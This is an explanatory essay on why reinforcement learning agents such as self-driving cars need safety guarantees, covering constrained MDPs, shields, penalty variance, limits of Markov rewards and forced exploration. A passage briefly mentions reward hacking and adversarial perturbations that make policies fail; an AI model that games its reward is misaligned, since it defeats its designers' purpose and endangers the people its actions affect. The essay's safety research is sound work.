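# Why reinforcement learning agents need safety guarantees in real-world settings

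## The argument for safety guarantees and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Programs trained this way have beaten top human players at Go, and engineers have applied the method to robots, data-centre cooling and driving. Bad driving can kill somebody, while bad play at Go only loses a game, and training an agent to maximise reward does not rule out dangerous behaviour. Many researchers therefore argue that an agent needs a safety guarantee before it acts in the real world. A safety guarantee is a proof that the agent will never do certain things, or that it will do them no more often than a stated limit.

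### A car that learns to overtake

A self-driving car behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic illustrates the terms. The state is everything that affects what happens next, here the positions and speeds of the car, the lorry and any oncoming vehicle. The car's actions are to hold back, pull out, accelerate, brake or pull back in. Its designers choose the reward, for instance a few points for time saved and a large deduction for a collision. The return is the total reward over one drive (an episode), often with later rewards counted for less. The policy is the rule the car uses to pick an action from what it observes, and training searches for a policy with a high return.

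At the start of that search, the policy has no information about what happens when the car pulls out. The car has to try it, sometimes at a bad moment, and learn from the result. Training has to balance exploration, which is trying actions to learn about them, with exploitation, which is using the best action found so far.

If the road had only a few hundred states, the policy could be a table with one row per state. Real roads have far too many, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a large formula with numerical weights that training adjusts. The network takes in an observation, such as a camera image or a list of distances, and typically outputs a score for each action. It must also score actions in situations that never came up in training to be useful on a road, but nothing guarantees that those scores are good.

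### Two mathematical models

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities P and a distribution μ over starting states. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Speeds belong in the car's state for that reason, since positions alone do not reveal whether a gap is closing. The agent's objective is to find the policy π that maximises the expected return:

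J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

E is the average over all the drives that π could produce, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards.

A constrained MDP adds a second signal, the cost C, and a limit d on its expected total:

maximise J(π) subject to K(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. If the cost C is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, the designers no longer have to decide how many saved seconds a collision is worth. However, the limit applies to an average, so without discounting, a limit of d = 0.01 permits a policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred.

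Other constraints are stricter. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven, among them limits on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, on the probability of ever visiting one, and on the cost at every single step with probability 1. They use a simple inequality to connect two of these:

P(at least one unsafe visit) ≤ E(number of unsafe visits)

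Limiting the expected number of unsafe visits per drive to 0.01 also limits the probability of any unsafe visit to 0.01, because every drive with an unsafe visit adds at least one to the count. This no longer holds on long drives when later visits are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 that ends the drive adds only about 0.007 to the expected total, so a policy certain to crash at that step would satisfy the limit d = 0.01.

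### Unsafe states and dangerous states

A safety specification defines what counts as unsafe, which neither model does. It states precisely what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated small probability. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises this informally as "something bad never happens", and its examples include a ban on collisions and a ban on reaching an unsafe position within 30 steps. The requirement that the car eventually gets past the lorry is a different kind of property. A parked car meets the ban on causing collisions, so a safety guarantee does not show that the agent is useful.

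A state is unsafe if it violates the specification, as a collision does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a state as dangerous if the environment could act so that an unsafe state becomes unavoidable, whatever the agent does. Suppose the car is alongside the lorry, in the oncoming lane, with a van so close that neither braking nor accelerating will clear the lane in time unless the van's driver slows down. The car hasn't hit anything yet, and the van's driver may well brake, but the state is dangerous because the car's safety now depends on what that driver does.

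In a finite model, a program can find the dangerous states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which, whatever action the agent takes, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are safe because in each one the agent has an action that keeps it among them, however the environment responds.

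In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) use a related idea for systems without randomness or other agents. Their viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever, and a system that leaves the kernel fails within finite time. They point out that forbidding failure one step at a time is not enough, because the agent may already be in a state where no action can prevent it. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses a wider category, safety-critical states, in which at least one available action is unsafe. Following the lorry while the van approaches is safety-critical because pulling out would be unsafe, but it is not dangerous because holding back is still safe.

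### The argument

With these terms the case for guarantees fits into five premises and a conclusion.

1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.
2. A policy can earn a high expected return and still reach unsafe states, both while it learns and afterwards.
3. Nobody can check a neural network's decisions by reading its weights.
4. An adversary can search for inputs on which the policy fails.
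5. Some deployments cannot tolerate such failures.
6. Therefore, in those deployments, developers must establish safety by some means other than the return that the policy earns.

An early version of the argument appears in *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a paper about a software tool of that name. The paper argues that learned policies come with no guarantee of avoiding unsafe behaviour, and that rewards generally cannot express complex safety requirements. A later *COOL-MC* paper on bridge maintenance (Gross, 2026) adds that the complexity of neural networks hides the reasoning behind each decision.

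Premise 1 is close to a definition. It implies that maximising expected return does not by itself account for the safety of intermediate decisions or the risks of exploration, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) states.

Premise 2 can hold even when the reward contains no mistake. Suppose a completed pass earns 10 points, a collision loses 10,000, and one pass in 10,000 ends in a collision. Attempting the pass is then worth about 10 − 1 = 9 points on average, against 0 for staying behind the lorry, so the best policy is to overtake. A fleet that makes 10,000 passes a day will have about one collision a day, even though every car is following the best policy for its reward. Rewards can also contain mistakes. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that hand-written rewards can overlook details, which opens the way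 to reward hacking (collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose), and that people find it hard to use feedback to convey safety rules that rarely apply. They add that even with a correct reward, a trained agent may do badly in states unlike those it trained on.

The first half of premise 2, about learning, holds because agents learn by exploring. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or injure nearby workers as it tries out ways to assemble a new product.

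Premise 3 concerns how a network differs from an ordinary program. If an engineer writes "pull out only when the gap ahead exceeds 400 metres", a colleague can read the rule and object to the number. A network has thousands of weights or more, and usually no single weight corresponds to such a rule. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes the network's complexity as hiding details crucial to its decisions. The premise is only that reading a network is no substitute for analysing it, not that analysis is impossible.

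Premise 4 adds an attacker. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to what a policy observes, chosen to make the policy act badly. Ordinary failure rates are averages over the situations that happen to occur, but an attacker picks the situation, so a failure that would occur once in a billion random observations can occur every time.

Premise 5 is partly a value judgement. Krasowski and colleagues count autonomous driving, human-robot collaboration and energy grids among the applications where failures are disastrous and must not happen at all. Others might class driving differently, because societies already accept some crashes from human drivers.

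The conclusion is weaker than many of its supporters would like, since "some means other than the return" could be a proof or extensive testing. Showing that a proof is necessary requires a further premise. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue that empirical validation alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. Their reason is specific to reinforcement learning, where a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next, so small errors can accumulate over a long drive and carry the car into situations that nobody tested.

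### Four kinds of assurance

| Kind | What it promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety encouraged through reward or cost | Training pushes the policy away from unsafe states, with no proven bound on how often it reaches them | The signal marks the right states, and training finds a good policy |
| Probabilistic guarantee | The probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a stated bound | A model whose probabilities are right, or err on the side of caution |
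| Hard guarantee | The agent never reaches an unsafe state | A model that covers everything the real system can do |
| Statistical evidence | The failure rate lies in a stated range, with stated confidence | Future conditions resemble those of the test |

The first three rows correspond roughly to the safety levels that Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) define for robots in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. If c is a quantity that should stay at or below zero, a hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step. A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. At the weakest level, the system only encourages c ≤ 0, for example through a penalty.

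Brunke and colleagues also put limits on expected total cost, the kind used in a constrained MDP, at the weakest level. This seems slightly harsh when the cost counts unsafe states without discounting and someone has proved that the limit holds, because the limit is then a probabilistic guarantee by the inequality above. However, deep learning methods generally estimate the expected cost from sampled drives, which doesn't prove that the limit holds.

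The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends on what the probability refers to and how long the guarantee lasts. A guarantee of 99.99% safety per step allows a violation on nearly one in ten drives of 1,000 independent steps. Any event with a fixed chance per step, however small, will eventually happen, so these guarantees often cover a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

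A hard guarantee requires a model that includes every possible behaviour of the real system, which Krasowski and colleagues call a conformant model, but it does not require probabilities. The model may be much simpler than reality and may include behaviours the real system never shows, as long as it omits none that the system can show. A verifier using such a model will therefore sometimes reject a safe action, but it never approves an unsafe one. Model checking can prove the guarantee by examining all the reachable states of a formal model, or a shield can enforce it by blocking or replacing actions not verified as safe. Marzari and colleagues distinguish proofs about single decisions from proofs about whole trajectories, and they warn that a policy that withstands disturbances at each step may still break the specification over many steps.

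Statistical evidence of safety doesn't require a model of how the agent works internally. If a car completes n independent drives without a collision, then with 95% confidence its collision rate per drive is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million drives without a collision, and no number of drives can show that it is zero.

### Doubts about the argument

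Reward may do more than premise 2 suggests. Massiani and colleagues examined the common practice of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward when the system fails. They proved that there is always a finite penalty above which the optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and does the original task as well as any safe controller could. Roughly, the reward a car could gain by accepting a crash has an upper limit, so a large enough penalty outweighs it.

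This result refutes the blanket claim that rewards cannot express safety, but its conditions are demanding. It assumes deterministic dynamics, whereas on a real road even holding back carries some risk, so no penalty brings the probability of a crash to zero. It also covers only the optimal controller, and Massiani and colleagues explicitly set aside the errors that a learned approximation introduces. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. Designers could choose an enormous one, but according to *CSPO* (2026), large penalties can make the training signal noisier and the resulting behaviour overly conservative. The theorem shows that a reward for safe driving can exist in a predictable world, but it does not establish that a particular trained network drives safely.

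Testing is a stronger candidate to replace proof. Testers can treat the agent as a black box, so premise 3 is hardly a problem for them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. When failures are rare, testers can use importance sampling, generating difficult scenarios more often than they occur on the road and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that black-box methods suit systems with neural network components, while white-box methods need information about a system's internals to prove anything.

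Whether testing can be enough depends on premise 5. If society can tolerate one serious failure in a million drives, enough driving can in principle show that a car meets that standard, and the record of robotaxis on public roads is evidence of this kind. Testing cannot show that a car will never have a serious failure. Failure rates estimated from testing also depend on assumptions about which disturbances are likely, and an adversary can deliberately cause ones that were assumed to be unlikely.

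The most serious doubt about safety guarantees is whether a proof about a model holds in the real world. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the formal problem. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the camera software mistakes an oncoming van for a shadow, the car pulls out even though the proof still holds for the model. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and world among the field's open problems.

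The specification can also be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) warns that correct specifications are hard to write and that inexpert users "may feel an unwarranted sense of security". Some specifications are deliberately weak. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers often prove "legal safety" for cars because they cannot rule out another driver swerving into one. Under this standard, unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as violations. A proof of legal safety does not show how often such collisions will happen.

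## What a reward can express and what it costs to learn from rare accidents

In the overtaking example above, the best policy crashed once in 10,000 passes because the points for passing outweighed the penalty for a collision. Increasing the penalty has two problems. The agent learns slowly from a penalty it almost never receives, and some goals cannot be expressed by any reward of the usual kind, whatever its size.

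### The price of a large penalty

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyses the problem of learning an overtaking manoeuvre. The return R of one attempt lies between −1 and 1 if there is no accident, with smooth, completed passes near 1. An accident gives R = −r. An accident with probability p therefore contributes only −pr to the expected return.

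Suppose the designers want the accident probability to stay at or below p. Rewards for accident-free driving range from −1 to 1, so reckless driving can gain a policy at most 2 points. A penalty of r = 2/p is therefore enough to make every policy that crashes more often than p worse than every policy that never crashes. If r is much smaller than 1/p, the expected penalty pr is negligible and training may well favour the reckless policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that r must be far above 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, the value they suggest, the penalty must be well over a billion on a scale where a perfect pass earns 1.

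Such a penalty makes the return extremely variable. Their Lemma 3 puts a lower bound on the variance:

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

The variance is the mean of R² minus the square of the mean of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the mean of R². The mean of R is at most pr + (1 − p) from zero, so the subtracted term is at most (pr + 1 − p)². When p is tiny and r is at least 1/p, this is small compared with pr². At r = 2/p the variance is about 4/p, so the signal gets noisier as a stricter safety target lowers p.

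Three imaginary policies show what this does to training. A completed pass earns 1, an abandoned one earns 0, and a crash costs r.

| Policy | Passes completed | Crashes | Expected return at r = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | All but the crashes | 1 in a million | 0.9 |
| Middling | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 0.94 |
| Cautious | 90% | 1 in a billion | 0.8999 |

The cautious policy completes 0.1 fewer passes per attempt than the reckless one and avoids almost one crash per million attempts, so it beats the reckless policy only if the crash penalty r exceeds about 0.1 / 0.000001 = 100,000. Even then the middling policy beats both, and the cautious one overtakes it only when r exceeds about 500,000. The penalty has to be this large because each safer policy needs a higher r to beat slightly less safe ones.

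At r = 100,000, the variance of the reckless policy's return is about 0.000001 × 100,000² = 10,000, so the standard deviation is about 100. The standard error of an average over n trials is about 100/√n, so estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 100 million trials.

Smaller samples are misleading as well as noisy. In a batch of 10,000 trials, the reckless policy has a 99% chance of never crashing, and its average return is then exactly 1, compared with 0.9 for the cautious policy. If the batch contains a crash, the average drops to about −9. Training therefore favours recklessness on most batches, with an occasional large correction towards caution.

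Raising the penalty further has a limited benefit because it increases the noise along with the lead. At r = 200,000, the cautious policy leads the reckless one by 0.1, but the reckless policy's standard deviation is now 200. The lead therefore reaches two standard errors only after 16 million trials. An arbitrarily large penalty reduces that to about 4 million trials, during which the reckless policy crashes about four times. Dividing all the rewards by a constant doesn't change the number of trials needed, because it shrinks the lead and the noise equally.

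### Why subtracting a baseline does not help

Many learning algorithms improve a policy by sampling drives to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights. After each drive, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that drive's actions more likely, in proportion to R, so noise in R makes the adjustment noisy.

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the return and use R − b. As long as b does not depend on the action chosen, the average adjustment stays the same. If returns all lie between 99 and 101, subtracting 100 leaves numbers between −1 and 1 and much less noise. But if almost every return is 1 and one in a million is −100,000, no single baseline is close to both. Subtracting the mean of 0.9 leaves 0.1 almost every time and −100,000.9 once in a million.

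A baseline that varies with the state could in principle do better, by being very low in states where a crash is likely. But the algorithm would have to learn those low values from the same rare crashes. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the high variance only moves from the return to the estimate of the baseline.

They also note that a policy with accident probability p needs about 1/p sampled drives, on average, to produce one accident. An algorithm cannot learn from a penalty that never appears in its training data. In their merging scenario, one attempt lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion attempts would take roughly 800 years of driving. The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because a safer policy produces fewer accidents to learn from. They addressed this by enforcing hard safety constraints outside the learned part of the system.

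### Oversampling rare events in a simulator

The 1/p bound holds for algorithms that encounter accidents at their natural frequency, but a simulator can make accidents more frequent. Importance sampling, introduced earlier as a way to estimate failure rates, does this and can reduce the number of drives needed. Simulators can also run in parallel, and ten thousand copies running at real-time speed would get through the 800 years in a month.

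Suppose the reckless policy crashes only when an oncoming car is speeding out of sight behind a bend. Such a car is there on one pass in 100,000, and the policy then crashes one time in ten, so the overall rate is still one crash in a million passes. The simulator can put the speeding car into half of all passes and correct for the excess by multiplying the return of each of those passes by 0.00002 and the return of every other pass by about 2. A crash now happens on one simulated pass in 20 and counts as −2 rather than −100,000. The average is still 0.9, but the variance falls from 10,000 to about 1.4, so 14,000 trials give the same precision that 100 million did before.

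This answers the sample-size objection well, as far as the simulator can be trusted. The designers have to know that speeding cars behind bends are the danger and how common those cars are: if they assume one pass in 100,000 and the true figure is one in 10,000, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate. A hazard that nobody programmed into the simulator gets no extra samples. The list of hazards also needs revising during training, because once a policy learns to wait at bends, any remaining crashes will happen elsewhere.

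### Goals that no standard reward expresses

So far, the only problem with the reward has been its size. A separate question is whether a suitable reward exists at all. Most theorems on this question concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on earlier events.

Whether a reward can express a task depends heavily on what "express" means. If the task is to follow a particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a suitable reward always exists. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct one by giving the agent a reward of +1 whenever it takes the action the policy would take, and −1 otherwise. This is not much use to a designer, because anyone who can write down that reward already has the policy.

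In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks that a designer specifies as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

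A smaller example shows why. A car passes two barriers, one after the other, and should pass both on the same side so that other drivers can predict it. Let the reward at the first barrier be a₁ for passing on the left and b₁ for the right, and at the second barrier a₂ and b₂. Then

(a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂) = (a₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + a₂)

The two consistent policies together earn exactly as much as the two inconsistent ones, so the consistent policies cannot both earn more than both inconsistent ones. A reward that depended on which side the car chose at the first barrier would solve the problem.

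Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share that had a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The fractions are weak evidence about driving because they come from random tasks in toy environments, but they suggest that the counterexamples are not isolated cases.

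The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that, in a finite environment, finds a matching Markov reward whenever one exists and reports failure when none does. Abel and colleagues tested it on a small grid with a goal, a fire and slippery floors, where the acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. The agent learned one of those policies under the computed reward, but the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led it to a slightly different policy. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, and nobody has one for a public road. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for a car trained in one city and deployed in another.

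*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies a stricter test to three classes of task, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly.

With several objectives, a single Markov reward provably cannot reproduce a ranking of policies unless the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. No weighting can express the rule "safety first, and speed only to break ties", because if speed has any positive weight, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough loss of safety, and if it has zero weight, it cannot break ties. A single Markov reward also cannot express the rule "be as fast as possible, provided the crash rate stays below a limit", except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

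Their second class is risk-sensitive tasks. A cautious designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, such as a square root, to the total. With the square root, the certain 5 scores higher than the gamble (2.24 against 1.66). But if the agent has already collected 100, the gamble scores higher (10.27 against 10.25). The right choice therefore depends on past reward, but a Markov reward cannot. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, the return of one must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's, so no Markov reward can apply any of the standard risk-averse functions to the total. The theorem assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy.

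The third class, modal tasks, concerns what could happen as well as what does. One example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. An ordinary reward can express this in any one known environment by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return, but no single reward expresses it in all environments, because those states depend on how the environment works.

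This last result is the most directly relevant to safety. An instruction to stay out of dangerous states, as defined earlier, is modal because whether a state is dangerous depends on what other drivers could do next. Skalse and Abate suggest that avoiding risky states, and not only unsafe ones, would make an agent more robust to errors in its simulator. To write that instruction as a reward, the designers would first have to identify the dangerous states, which takes the same model of the environment that a verifier needs.

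Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, though they concede that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. They argue that training seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also compare imperfect policies correctly. That seems right for the policies training might plausibly produce. It is less clear why a reward must rank two hopeless policies correctly, and a designer could accept a reward that gets only those comparisons wrong.

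### What the reward hypothesis requires

The opposing tradition starts from the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field. It holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it is true. They treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the preference if and only if it obeys five axioms:

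- Completeness: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

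The value u of a history then satisfies u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is the first step, h is everything after it, and r(t) is the reward for that step. The discount γ(t) may vary from step to step.

Each awkward task violates at least one of the axioms. The same-side task, in which the car should pass both barriers on the same side, violates the fifth. Passing the second barrier on the left is better than passing it on the right if the car passed the first on the left, and worse if it passed the first on the right. The difference in value between the two options therefore changes sign, but the axiom only allows it to be multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1.

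A limit on expected cost violates independence. Suppose the limit is one crash per million drives, and a slow policy just meets it while a fast policy crashes twice per million. The slow policy is preferable. But if each policy is mixed half and half with leaving the car parked, both mixtures meet the limit and the fast one becomes preferable. One can equally read this as a failure of reward to express a sensible rule or as a strange feature of the rule, which allows a car to drive dangerously one day if it stays parked another.

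Giving safety absolute priority violates continuity. Someone who thinks no time saved justifies any added risk of death will never find a gamble between a fast trip and a fatal crash that is exactly as good as a slow trip. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from such cases that a reward can encode only goals whose parts are comparable and share a common scale. Most drivers accept a small risk of death to save time, so continuity may describe their behaviour better than their stated principles do. A designer who writes a reward has to set an exchange rate between time and risk of death, even though a regulator might refuse to name one.

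Bowling and colleagues also show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the change in the value of the history so far. They consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first result, because the total is then always 1. A policy without memory cannot do this, but it can if the first result is added to the state.

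Memory therefore resolves the objections based on the same-side task and risk-sensitive tasks, but it adds complexity. Abel and colleagues note that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, though a car would often need only a small part of its history, such as which side it last used. Memory does not help with absolute priorities, because they violate continuity, and a record of the past does not show what other drivers could do next.

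### The case that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities, including perception, planning and social skill, can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. They distinguish this bolder claim, about the abilities an agent acquires by pursuing a reward, from Sutton's hypothesis about the goals a reward can represent.

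Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had tried to program openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together, and it also learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody had rewarded caution directly. Similarly, a car penalized heavily enough for each collision might learn to keep its distance, anticipate hidden pedestrians and slow down in fog. This is a serious argument against the view that designers must specify each element of safe driving.

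Rare accidents give an agent little to learn from. Every game of Go ends in a result, and a program can lose millions of games without harm, but a competent car almost never crashes and so almost never gets the feedback a crash would provide. Silver and colleagues say that learning from long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. Designers can supply some by penalising near misses, which are much more common than crashes. The reward then reflects how well the car avoids near misses, and somebody has to decide what counts as one and how large its penalty should be relative to the penalty for a crash.

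The claim also assumes an agent that is good at maximising its reward, perhaps through algorithms that nobody has yet discovered. Silver and colleagues add that many different rewards may produce similar abilities, which makes an agent's ability weaker evidence that it is safe. For example, a car could become excellent at predicting other drivers under a reward that gives it reason to cut in front of them.

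Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among the things a single reward can represent, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The two positions are mostly compatible, because a reward can express risk aversion if the state includes a running total, but generally not otherwise.

### Penalties and limits

A more technical defence of reward concerns limits on expected cost. In the notation introduced earlier, the designers want the highest expected return J(π) subject to an expected cost K(π) of at most d. They can instead set a price λ for each unit of cost and maximise

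J(π) − λ(K(π) − d)

This is an ordinary problem with a single reward, R − λC. If the cost is 1 for each collision, λ is the collision penalty. Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that, for a general class of policies, the penalised and constrained problems have the same best achievable value when λ is right. The result holds approximately for policies built from a sufficiently flexible network. Varying λ in the penalised problem gives the best available trade-offs between return and cost, as does varying d in the constrained problem.

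This largely answers the objection that a penalty cannot replace a limit. The two problems have the same best value, but they may not have the same best policy. Suppose overtaking earns 1 and crashes twice in a million attempts, waiting earns 0 and never crashes, and the limit is one crash in a million. The best permitted policy is to overtake half the time. If the penalty λ is below 500,000, the best penalised policy is always to overtake, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 500,000, it is always to wait. At exactly 500,000, every mixture of overtaking and waiting scores the same, so training on the penalised reward does not favour the half-and-half policy.

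*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with two requirements. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a location between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step is optimal. Yet every fixed pair of weights either leads the agent to neglect a region or makes all policies equally good. Under the right weights, the optimal policy is always among the best, but other policies may score equally well.

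Csaba Szepesvári traces the problem to randomness in his essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained MDP may not. He adds that engineers would find it hard to defend a car that makes random decisions, because randomness complicates accountability and explanation. If random policies are ruled out, deciding whether any remaining policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

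For a single safety limit, the flaw is less serious than it looks, because a penalty somewhat above the critical value yields a policy that meets the limit and gives up only some return, as the always-waiting car does. When several requirements conflict, as in the two-region example, raising every weight does not solve the problem.

The designers still have to find λ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that suitable weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the designers usually don't know. In the overtaking example, the critical value of 500,000 follows directly from the crash rate. Some algorithms adjust λ during training instead, but they still have to estimate the crash rate, and crashes are just as rare when the penalty is rewritten as a limit. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 crashes, and therefore about 100 million drives at the natural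 frequency, the same number as before.

### How far the theorems reach

The impossibility theorems show that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, but they don't establish whether a particular driving task is one of them. A Markov reward can express the task of avoiding collisions. An undiscounted reward of −1 for a collision that ends the drive, and 0 otherwise, ranks policies exactly by their probability of a collision, so a policy that keeps the car parked ranks highest. Difficulties arise when the same reward must also encourage progress. Much then depends on whether the designers will accept a set amount of added collision risk for a given amount of progress.

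The axioms of Bowling and colleagues, the zero duality gap, and Massiani and colleagues' sufficient penalty all concern only the best policy under some reward. They don't cover the policy that a network reaches after a finite number of drives.

Lemma 3 is closer to practice, but it measures the noise in the return, not the safety of the resulting policy. A network might avoid crashes it has never experienced by generalising from near misses or from the many crashes it had early in training, or it might not. We cannot tell which from the lemma, or from the return, because when accidents occur at their natural frequencies, the average over fewer than a few million drives does not reliably distinguish a policy that crashes once in a million attempts from one that is a thousand times safer.

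## Unsafe states visited during learning

A self-driving car that starts with no information about roads has to take a harmful action before training can lower that action's score. One crash is rarely enough, because the network may treat the same mistake at another speed, or on another road, as a new situation. A new policy crashes often, and early in training those crashes are its main source of information about danger. Once the policy drives well, it crashes too rarely to learn much from crashes.

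The harm from visiting an unsafe state depends on whether the agent can recover. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get the agent from any state to any other. In such an environment, a mistake only delays the agent. This is true of a simulator that resets after every crash, but not of a road, where no sequence of actions can undo a fatal collision.

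### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and asked what happens to an agent that is certain to end up acting as well as possible. Their setting is much broader than an MDP. It allows any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that 1 means maximal reward forever.

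An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

Here hₜ is everything that has happened before time t, and V\* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from then on. The definition ignores past mistakes, so an agent stuck in a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could there. A weaker version only requires the gap to vanish on average over time.

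The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. An agent that found such a course of action could stop looking for a better one.

The central step is a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose that a car controlled by such an agent keeps meeting oncoming lorries, and that it swerves towards one seven times and then never again. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one until the eighth swerve, after which every reward is maximal forever. Though absurd, this world could be simulated by a computer, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too. Because the agent never makes the eighth swerve, its experience and behaviour are the same in both worlds. But in the second world, each new lorry is a chance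 to reach a value of 1, while the agent's value stays below 1 by the No Heaven Assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts the agent's optimality. The agent must therefore keep swerving, however badly the earlier swerves went.

The same argument applies to any computable action sequence of any fixed length, in any recognisable situation that recurs forever. If one such sequence destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the probability of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is below 1 in 20,000.

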